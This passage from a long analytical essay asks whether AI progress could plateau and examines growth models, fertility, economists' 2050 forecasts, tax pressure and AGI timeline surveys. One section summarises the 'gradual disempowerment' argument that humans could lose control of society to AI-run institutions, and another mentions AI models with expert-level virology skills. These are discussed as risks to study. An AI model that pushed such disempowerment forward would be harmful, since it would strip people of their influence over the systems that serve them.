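Even a tenfold boost only doubles the ceiling. The boost causes a burst of growth, but people then use up the easier ideas sooner, and after 50 years, growth is slow in every row. If researchers took decades to adopt AI, the burst would be weaker and last longer.

A tenfold boost across all of science is also a lot to expect from today's AI. Cotra estimates that even Anthropic, with researchers working about ten times as fast, sped up its algorithmic progress by far less than tenfold. Most other fields would probably gain less because their experiments are slower.

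Cheaper computing could add a more lasting gain. A model that never improves can still run in more copies, or spend longer on each problem. Suppose 1% more computing raises research effort by s%, 1% more people raises it by (1 − s)%, and computing grows by c% a year. Research effort then grows by

s × c − (1 − s) × η

With η at 1%, this shows how fast computing would have to grow.

| s | Growth in computing that offsets the loss of researchers | Growth in computing that keeps technology growing at 1% |
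|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% a year | 39% a year |
| 0.2 | 4% a year | 19% a year |
| 0.5 | 1% a year | 7% a year |

The middle column looks achievable, since chip density used to grow by about 35% a year, but improving chips also takes human researchers. If the number of chip researchers fell by 1% a year, density growth would start at 35% and stay above 4% a year for nearly 70 years, using Jones's β of 0.2 for chips. With s at 0.2, that growth could offset the loss of researchers until almost the end of the century. Density would eventually level off at about 33,000 times today's level, although physical limits would probably stop its growth much earlier.

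The calculation also assumes that computing can always replace people to the same extent. If some research tasks limit overall progress and only people can do them, s will fall as computing becomes abundant, and each extra copy will add less than the last. Frozen AI could therefore plausibly make up for a shrinking research workforce for several decades, but it probably couldn't keep growth at its old rate.

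GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run* points out that similar models can lead to either explosive growth or an Empty Planet, depending on whether machines can take over the search for ideas. Today's AI can do this in parts of mathematics, but if it stalled at this level, much of the rest of science would still need people.

### Is AI speeding up science?

Outside mathematics, it is much harder to tell how much AI helps. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a 2026 *Nature* study by Hao and colleagues, which found that AI tools expand individual scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science as a whole. Both effects matter for growth. If AI draws more researchers to the same topics, they will waste some of the extra effort duplicating one another's work.

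Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, worry that AI will make this kind of problem worse. The number of papers was already growing much faster than scientific progress, partly because universities and funders reward publishing. AI could widen the gap by making papers easier to write. It also makes errors easier to make, because it lets researchers use methods they don't fully understand. Narayanan and Kapoor had already found more than 600 papers affected by mistakes in how researchers used machine learning.

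Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists other limits on laboratories, including failed experiments, waiting lists for shared equipment, and approvals, which can take months, for work on people, animals and dangerous pathogens. Training an independent scientist takes years. An AI that suggests ten times as many experiments doesn't help much if a laboratory can still run only one of them.

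These are good reasons to doubt that more papers mean faster growth, but they don't show that AI will slow science overall. Researchers can use the same tools to find errors in old papers, and better predictions can spare them some failed experiments. During a long plateau, funders would also have decades to stop rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry is therefore more convincing for the next ten years than for the next hundred. The need for physical experiments will probably last longer.

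### More researchers from fewer people

The number of researchers can rise while the population falls, as long as a larger share of people do research. Jones himself raises this possibility in a passage reproduced in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*. Poverty in China and India and barriers to women have kept many talented people from becoming inventors. Removing those obstacles could increase research effort for decades.

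But raising the share of people who do research is another one-time gain, because the share can't exceed 100%. A tenfold rise would have the same effect on the ceiling as AI that made researchers ten times as productive. Past growth also depended heavily on temporary gains. The same post quotes an estimate that 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of yearly American growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources. The Center for Global Development also expects less discrimination and a greater focus on innovation to prolong rapid progress, but it still expects growth in living standards to slow eventually. It adds that ten billion people living sustainably with slowly improving technology would be no reason to panic.

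### Could births recover?

Some groups have far more children than others, and their children tend to have larger families too. Over enough generations, such groups could make up most of the population. A 2019 paper on this effect, which the economist Robin Hanson discusses in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, estimated that world fertility would reach 2.21 births per woman in 2100 if people partly inherit the tendency to have children, compared with 1.82 if they don't.

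*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) shows why a high-fertility group might still shrink. Suppose women in the group have an average of 1.2 daughters, but only 80% of those daughters have large families themselves. Although the group's fertility is above replacement, each generation is then 0.96 times as large as the last (1.2 × 0.8), unless enough people join from outside.

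High-fertility groups are also having fewer children. Arenberg and colleagues found that fertility fell in 46 of the 48 countries they studied, most of them poorer, and in all 16 groups into which they divided India's population. Among religious American women, it fell by about 20% between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, a decline similar to that among other women.

The argument for a recovery is stronger for groups with very large families. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman. With 3.5 daughters per woman, a group grows even if only 30% of the daughters follow their mothers' example. But a group of a million people that doubled every 30 years would need almost 400 years to reach 8 billion. Such groups could eventually end a population decline, but too late to help growth much this century.

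Governments have had little success in raising births. Singapore has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, but its fertility fell to a record low of 0.87 births per woman in 2025. When Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get, the yearly birth rate rose briefly, but the number of children women had over their lives didn't change. Better policies might still prevent the most extreme declines. According to BioEdge, one study projected that 94 countries and territories would have fewer than 1.3 births per woman in 2100, but only 30 would if governments adopted family-support policies.

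Researchers at IIASA, an institute in Austria, reply that persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable. That may be right for a single country, which can use ideas from abroad, but it doesn't solve Jones's problem, because the world as a whole has no outside source of ideas.

### Hanson's innovation pause

Hanson reaches a conclusion similar to Jones's in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. He assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which grows until some date and then shrinks. If it doubles every D years before the peak and halves every H years afterwards, all the innovation after the peak equals what continued growth would have produced in

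D × log2(1 + H ÷ D) years

With a doubling time of 24 years and a halving time of 60, this is about 43 years. Hanson supposes the peak is 30 years away, which leaves about 73 years' worth of innovation at the old pace. Other halving times give totals between 58 and 92 years. After that, he expects a pause that could last for centuries, until the population recovers. Jones's formula gives a similar answer for the period of decline, since a 59% gain equals about 46 years of growth at 1%. The match is partly luck, because Hanson doesn't model ideas getting harder to find in the same way.

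In an earlier post, *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson wrote that innovation in a shrinking economy "grinds to a halt", and a reader objected that it only slows down. Both are partly right in Jones's model, where new ideas never stop arriving but their total effect has a limit. Hanson also points out that a shrinking economy loses economies of scale, so a chip factory, for example, would have to spread its costs over fewer customers. Jones's simple model leaves this out, so the slowdown could be worse than the model predicts.

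Another reader doubted that population matters so much, and thought much better institutions could produce more innovation than today with a tenth of the people. That is possible, but in the formula those institutions would have to make each person more than ten times as effective at research, and they would still raise the ceiling only once.

Hanson's solution is to build human-level AI that can replace the missing people, which he thought would be quite a challenge in the time available. AI has since improved so much that 60 years or more looks like ample time. The deadline would matter only if AI stalled for decades. A stall that long would also become harder to end, because each generation would have fewer people to look for the idea that could end it.

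## What would life in a settled plateau look like?

In a settled plateau, people have stopped expecting AI to transform society soon, and they have organised work, schooling and law around the AI they have. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about the economy of such a world. It collected forecasts for the United States in 2030 and 2050 from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting events, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

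### What economists expect by 2050

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030, whether or not anyone put it to use. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, AI can do nearly all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. By METR's measurements, the leading models had roughly reached the slow scenario's level in software before the survey closed.

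The table gives the economists' median forecasts for 2050, first with everything taken into account and then assuming the rapid scenario.

| | Recent value | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
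| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 40% | 62% |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

AI specialists expected faster growth, but their median forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario was only 5.3%. Much of the expected fall in labour force participation comes from ageing, since economists forecast a rate of 59.2% even if AI progressed slowly.

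The economists' most common reason for expecting so little change was that past technologies such as electricity, cars and personal computers spread slowly and unevenly. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of the gains. And they doubted that anyone could build power stations, chip factories and data centres fast enough for explosive growth.

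These forecasts may be too cautious. Karger and colleagues think the prominent historical data on the survey website may have pulled the answers towards the past. The economists were also much less sure about the rapid scenario, where their typical 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. The survey had no question about who would hold power, so it gives no evidence on whether people would still be in control.

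If the American economy grew at a constant 2.5% a year, it would be 1.8 times its 2026 size in 2050 and 6.2 times in 2100. At 3.5%, it would be 2.3 times as large in 2050 and nearly 13 times in 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, puts the 2050 economy at $43.7 trillion overall and $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario. If the population grew by 0.3% a year, income per person in 2100 would be about five times today's with 2.5% economic growth and ten times with 3.5%.

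The typical household would gain far less. In the economists' overall forecast, median household income rises only 16% above its 2023 level, about 0.5% a year, while the economy nearly doubles. If that pace continued, the median household would earn about $122,000 in 2100, one and a half times as much as in 2023. More retired households, a smaller share of output for workers and greater inequality could explain part of the gap. But respondents forecast each quantity separately, so the median forecasts may not be consistent with each other, and some economists may have extended the past trend in household income.

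### Three versions of everyday life

The survey didn't ask directly about a plateau, so the sketches below are inferences from what AI can do now, how firms adopt it and how bottlenecks affect prices.

| Version | Nearly free | Relatively expensive | Who earns from what stays scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen capability | Drafts, translation, routine code, basic tutoring | Checked work, care, repairs, housing | People who can vouch for AI's work, skilled trades, landowners |
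| Slow diffusion | Digital services from lightly regulated firms | Medicine, law, construction | Fast-moving firms, licensed professionals |
| Lasting jaggedness | Software, proofs and designs that a computer can test | Work that is hard to grade or that needs hands and trust | People with rare skills that AI lacks |

If AI froze at its December 2026 level, using it would become an ordinary skill, like driving. Schools could teach students to spot its mistakes, knowing that it would still make the same ones in ten years. People choosing a career could see which tasks AI couldn't do. Firms would take decades to reorganise around it, so output could keep rising for some time before the gains ran out. AI developers would probably earn less, because their rivals would catch up once the best systems stopped improving, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of chips and electricity.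 Most of the benefit would then go to users. Some would go to landowners, since people who spend less on software have more to spend on housing.

Slow diffusion would make life vary more from place to place. A new accounting firm might prepare a tax return for a few dollars while an old one across the street charged hundreds. Firms would eliminate many jobs by not replacing workers who retired, rather than by dismissing people, so young people would have the most trouble finding work. The economists' forecast that AI will assist 40% of working hours in 2050, up from 5.3% in August 2026, fits this version, since people would still work most of their hours without AI. This would be the least settled of the three worlds, because the gap between what AI could do and what people used it for would keep growing, and a company or government that suddenly closed it could gain a large advantage.

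If AI stayed jagged, good at some tasks and poor at others, a worker's pay would depend on how much of the job AI could do. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. Automating three quarters of a radiologist's tasks can raise her wage, because the remaining quarter becomes the bottleneck, but a driver whose whole job AI can do will earn less. Employment could fall in both cases. If each radiologist can handle four times as many patients and demand only doubles, hospitals need half as many radiologists.

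Work that AI can't do pays well only if few people can do it. Economists expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force to 52.5% by 2050, and to 57% in the rapid scenario. If many former office workers retrained as carers, families could spend a larger share of their budgets on care without carers becoming rich.

Growth figures might also miss some of the largest improvements. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more to people than AI's effect on output, and raises the possibility of several more decades of healthy life. Jagged AI could help by proposing treatments, although patients would still have to wait for clinical trials.

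### Paying for public services

Most European governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital, so automation can make the economy richer while weakening public finances. Suppose a government taxes wages at 40% and capital income at 20%. If AI shifts 5% of national income from workers to owners of capital, revenue falls by 1% of national income, because that 5% is now taxed at a rate 20 percentage points lower.

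Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled how further automation would affect public finances in the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and another 2.5% in public services. Output rises by 12%, but the deficit grows by nearly 1% of output if tax rates stay the same and public services keep up with what people want. Almost all of that increase comes from lost tax revenue. The rising relative cost of public services adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

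Governments could avoid the squeeze by letting services grow more slowly. In the model, they can expand public services by 7.3% without worsening the deficit, but people want an 11.3% expansion. If governments don't expand services at all, the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of output. The model compares an economy before and after automation and leaves out unemployment and interest on debt, so it can't show how hard the years in between would be.

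The main scenario resembles slow diffusion, with the public sector adopting AI later than the private sector. Under frozen capability, the squeeze would probably happen once and then stop, although an ageing population would keep adding to costs. Lasting jaggedness could be harder on governments if AI never learned to nurse or teach. These comparisons are inferences, since Bastani and colleagues didn't model the three versions.

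Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *The future of tax policy* that taxes will have to fall mainly on something other than labour. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they suggest relying on consumption taxes first. They have in mind AI that can do virtually all valuable work, but governments could respond in the same way to a smaller fall in labour's share of income. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, thinks the worry about falling labour income is overstated and that governments shouldn't change the tax base in anticipation of it. The outcome may depend on whether people find new work. In simulations for *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income dips during automation and then recovers to a level that depends on how many new tasks appear.

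Voters and economists might also disagree about what to do for people who lose their jobs. In the survey, 57% of the public supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wanted one, compared with 14% of economists. Retraining was popular with both.

### What keeps a plateau steady

A capability stall discourages the investment that could end it. Suppose an AI company spends $10 billion on a new model that brings in only $6 billion of extra revenue. Investors are unlikely to pay $30 billion for the next one, and some researchers will leave for other fields. Having less money and fewer people makes a breakthrough less likely, which makes the field look even less promising.

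This works less well if AI is still improving and only a few bottlenecks hold back the economy, because removing one of them would still bring large economic gains.

Law and professional training would also slow change somewhat. Regulators might spend ten years agreeing how doctors should check one kind of diagnostic system, while courts decide who pays for its mistakes and medical schools teach the procedure. A better system that worked differently would have to go through much of this again. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) includes this kind of lock-in, along with organised opposition, among the social mechanisms that can redirect a technology.

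People would also keep many tasks that require someone to be accountable. A patient can sue a surgeon and voters can remove a minister, but neither can punish a piece of software. This accountability can become a formality, though. A doctor who signs off on 200 AI diagnoses an hour has 18 seconds to check each one, so her signature mainly serves to identify who is to blame for a mistake.

All of these forces are weaker between rival countries. If an army believes its enemy is about to automate, no court or professional body will make it wait.

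### Dangers that remain

Weak links would still make society easier to harm than to improve, as Jones warns. Better scheduling software can help a hospital treat a few more patients, but if an attacker locks its records, the hospital may have to turn patients away, however good its doctors are.

This danger would remain even if AI stopped improving, because some existing systems already have worrying skills. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes a test of 322 questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists. Several models outperformed most of the human experts. Answering questions is easier than producing a virus, but the models would still be available during a plateau, and running them would probably get cheaper.

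If AI stopped improving, defenders would have more time to fix software and screen orders for dangerous DNA without facing a more capable attacker every few months. Slow diffusion would be worse for them, because attackers can use the newest AI at once while a water company is still waiting for approval to use it.

To estimate how much protection is worth, Jones starts with the value economists often place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, or roughly 5% of GDP a year over 20 years. By the same arithmetic, a 0.1% risk would justify spending about 0.5% of GDP a year. Jones notes that this leaves out how well the spending would work.

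Surveillance doesn't need much better AI either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even a dictator depends on police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or join a coup. Software that recognises faces and sorts messages lets a government watch many more people with fewer staff. A small group could use it to make its rule permanent, which would end the plateau.

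Concentrated ownership could lead to a similar loss of control more slowly. The richest tenth of American households have held 80% of the country's wealth before, most recently in 1939. But if a few companies owned the AI that every other business relied on, they could use their profits to lobby against competition and higher taxes. This is more likely under slow diffusion than after a freeze, because a freeze would give rivals time to catch up.

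### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without a sudden advance in AI and without any AI system trying to seize power. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in more and more roles. Organisations that insist on using people lose out to those that don't.
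3. As people become less necessary, they have less money and bargaining power with which to defend their interests.
4. Companies and governments that benefit from the change use their growing influence to remove the remaining obstacles.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make few important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

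The full argument assumes that AI can eventually replace people in almost every role. That is possible if AI spreads slowly but keeps improving, and impossible if it stays at today's level or still has large gaps in its abilities. If workers still received half of all income in 2050, as economists expect, governments would have good reason to keep them healthy and educated.

Governments that rely on oil revenue show what can happen when this dependence weakens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, warns that states funded by AI could neglect their citizens as some oil states do. The comparison is useful, but institutions that exist before the money arrives can make a large difference. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

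People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs, even if AI never improves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose newspapers whose editors follow AI's advice attract more readers than other newspapers. Those newspapers will grow, and if the advice steadily favours certain stories, the news will change even though a person approved every article.

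People can delegate a decision to AI and still control it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A city that lets AI assign school places is still in control if councillors can change the rules and staff can take over. After 30 years, the councillors might still have the same legal powers, but there might be no staff left who know how to run the system without AI.

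Jedlička objects that such scenarios describe only the feedback that makes things worse. People notice when they lose jobs or rights, and they organise, vote and strike. The objection is strong where the harm is visible, but people are less likely to protest against advice that seems helpful. Resistance also works best while employers and governments still need people, as they would for most of a plateau. Kulveit and colleagues therefore recommend tracking how many major business decisions AI makes and how much of the economy it accounts for, so that people can see their influence shrinking while they can still recover it.

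## How likely is a long plateau?

Forecasters rarely give a probability for a plateau. They usually forecast when AGI will arrive, but a plateau also depends on whether AGI would speed up economic growth and whether it would change who runs society. An economist might expect AGI by 2035 and ordinary growth until 2060, while a security analyst might expect someone to seize power with AI weapons before either AGI or fast growth. People call all such forecasts "timelines", which hides the difference. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events the word can refer to, including the development of a particular capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death.

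### When will AGI arrive?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's survey from April and May 2026. The paper defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

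The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050. Because that date assumes AGI arrives this century, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is below 50%.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives this century | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

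The overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. That date is approximate because the calculation combines median answers as if one person had given them all. Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The question is about what panellists will agree on, and they could argue for years about whether a system qualifies. A forecast of the panel's opinion is easy to mistake for a forecast of the event itself. Readers found that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had misinterpreted another question that depended on the panel's opinion, and the institute corrected the error. LEAP's definition of AGI also requires a commercial product, so a company could use AGI internally for some time before the definition was met. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their best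 coding and research systems for internal use.

Wording made an even larger difference in the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

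Respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year gap is not an estimate of how long AI will take to spread through the economy. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, and Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made people think of more obstacles. Forecasts for tasks also varied with the way the question was asked. People who named a year for a given probability reached 50% in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for given years reached it in 34.

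AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the newest in this series, came out in 2026, but Globaia notes that the survey took place in December 2024. Its results therefore don't reflect how researchers reacted to progress since then.

Several forecasters did react in November 2026, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it than have the world's best human researchers but no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

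This was a sudden change. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had moved their forecasts only slightly earlier. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now think it is. They have several possible explanations for the error but no firm conclusion.

Their new forecast combines several methods, most of which put the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on the same recent evidence from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Mowshowitz thinks the date is slightly more likely than not to be after 2027, and warns that small changes in acceleration can move it a long way. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covers the wider shift among experts. For example, the forecasting group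 Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

### Would AGI speed up growth?

All these dates concern what AI will be able to do. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely global technological progress was to be dramatically faster after machines could do every task. The median researcher gave a 20% chance of this within two years and an 80% chance within 30 years. A delay of up to 30 years would leave time for gradual change, but would be too short for a plateau lasting most of a century.

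Economists are more cautious. They gave AI a 14% chance of surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and their median forecast for American GDP growth in 2050 if that happened was only 3.5%. Part of the difference is that the researchers were forecasting technological progress, which doesn't necessarily raise GDP at the same rate.

Anthropic's employees and the American public disagree mainly about capability. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of their present job AI could take over by 2030. Most of the staff who responded said at least 80%, but only 5% of American workers did. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff have a commercial interest in AI and many do work that AI is well suited to, so their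 forecasts for their own jobs may not apply to other people's.

This helps explain why arguments about AI's future often go unresolved. Better benchmark results might narrow the disagreement between Anthropic and the public, but they would do little to change the mind of an economist who already expects AGI and thinks factories, laws and customers will change slowly.

### Would society change decisively?

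LEAP's panellists also forecast AI's importance on the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, which leaves 30% for level 7 or below.

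Electricity changed nearly everything about daily life without permanently raising American growth, so a plateau would be compatible with AI ranking at level 8, the same as electricity, or below. Experts therefore assign about 65% probability to outcomes that could be plateaus, at least until 2040. But the scale measures AI's importance, not who is in control, so a dictator could make his rule permanent with AI that ranked no higher than electricity.

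These expectations are rising. Among people who answered both this survey and one nine months earlier, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly changed.

A crowd forecast on Aaronson and Barak's five worlds seems closer to this question. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) gave 29.9% to Futurama, 26.3% to AI-Dystopia and 18.3% to Singularia, which leaves about 25% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together. Civilisation recognisably continues in Futurama and AI-Dystopia, which together have 56%.

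But that 56% isn't the chance of a plateau, since either world could follow a burst of growth or the rise of a permanent ruling elite. The forecast will also be hard to score in 2050, because the essay gives no measurable test of whether life has gone well enough to count as Futurama. And forecasters who predict human extinction can't be rewarded if they're right. The 56% is best read as a sign that the 245 forecasters didn't agree on one future.

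### How good have past forecasts been?

Recent forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, concluded that general-purpose AI was improving faster than many experts had anticipated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups, including his own, with what happened over 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that forecasters also underestimated progress on difficult programming problems.

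| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% on a hard coding benchmark in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |
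| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI completes 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |

Some of these misses are less dramatic than they look. A reader pointed out that the coding benchmark had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Other forecasts missed only on timing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. An early success doesn't make that forecast wrong, but the researchers' forecast of 2054 is much harder to defend.

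Aggressive forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been too fast. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on a standard software engineering benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate later revised to about 75%. That is a small error for a forecast many people considered extreme. At 75% of the predicted pace, a development expected to take two years would take two years and eight months.

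Good short-term forecasts may be little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a contest with 413 participants, whose combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Next year's benchmark scores don't depend much on whether progress will stop in 2035, so a good record of predicting them is weak evidence about a plateau.

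Confident forecasts of economic change have done worse. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would write 90% of code in 2025. The sample is tiny, and these predictions were chosen because they had attracted attention.

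The individual predictions are more useful than the overall score. The prediction about code was more early than wrong, at least at AI companies. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 Claude was writing 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists still hasn't come true, five years after its deadline.

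Most of the forecasters Todd compared correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. They slightly underestimated its use, since most had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 and the share was 5.7%. Forecasts for 2030 will be a better test. Tetlock and Karger's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by then, more than three times the share in August 2026.

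The cautious economic forecasts have been right so far, but this is only weak evidence for them, since growth could look ordinary in 2026 even if explosive growth were a few years away.

Political forecasts may be even less reliable. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 forecast of 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. He was mostly right about technology, including chatbots that reason in writing and then become agents, but mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. Whether people keep control of AI is partly a political question, so good forecasts of capability may not help much with it.

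### A probability tree

A probability tree with illustrative numbers can show how these disagreements fit together. The first branch is LEAP's 80% chance of AGI this century. The second is an assumed 40% chance that, if AGI arrives, economic change stays gradual until 2100. That 40% is twice what the median AI researcher's answer about technological progress would suggest, to allow for the economists' doubts.

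- No AGI this century: 20%
- AGI, but slow economic change: 0.80 × 0.40 = 32%
- Decisive change: 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%

Suppose the evidence that AI is accelerating AI research raises the chance of AGI to 95%, and the weak-link models separately raise the chance of gradual change after AGI to 60%.

| What we accept | No AGI | AGI, slow change | Decisive change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 20% | 32% | 48% |
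| Research is accelerating | 5% | 38% | 57% |
| Weak links hold back growth | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Both | 5% | 57% | 38% |
| Research is accelerating, and AI soon removes the weak links | 5% | 19% | 76% |

The evidence about research cuts the chance of no AGI by three quarters, but it makes decisive change only nine percentage points more likely, because some of the futures that gain AGI still change slowly. Weak links don't affect whether AGI arrives, but they move 16 percentage points of probability from decisive change to slow change. Someone who accepts both arguments ends up with a 62% chance of avoiding decisive change, compared with 52% for someone who accepts neither.

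That result is fragile because it depends more on how AI affects bottlenecks than on whether AGI arrives. The last row keeps the 95% chance of AGI but lowers the chance of slow change from 60% to 20%, assuming AI that can improve itself can also design robots, speed up experiments and get around other bottlenecks. The chance of avoiding decisive change then falls to 24%.

Early AGI also makes slow change harder to sustain. If AGI arrives in 2030, the economy has to absorb it gradually for 70 years to reach 2100 without a decisive transition, compared with 30 years if it arrives in 2070. Economists who expect ordinary growth for the next 10 or 15 years may be right, but that wouldn't give us much reason to expect it in 2090.

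Some futures without decisive economic change aren't plateaus, either. A war or an international ban could prevent AGI, and a small group could take lasting control without fast growth. If one in ten of the futures in the first two branches ended this way, the starting 52% would fall to about 47%. But LEAP's definition requires AI to beat professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so AI could fall short in a few of them and still transform the economy. Some futures in the "no AGI" branch may therefore belong under decisive change.

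### Stall or slow change?

Slow economic change now looks more likely than a capability stall. Slow change only requires the economy to continue as it has for 150 years, whereas a stall would end a decade of AI progress that METR has found is speeding up. The forecasting record also supports this view. People have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, while those who expected it to transform the economy quickly have mostly been wrong so far.

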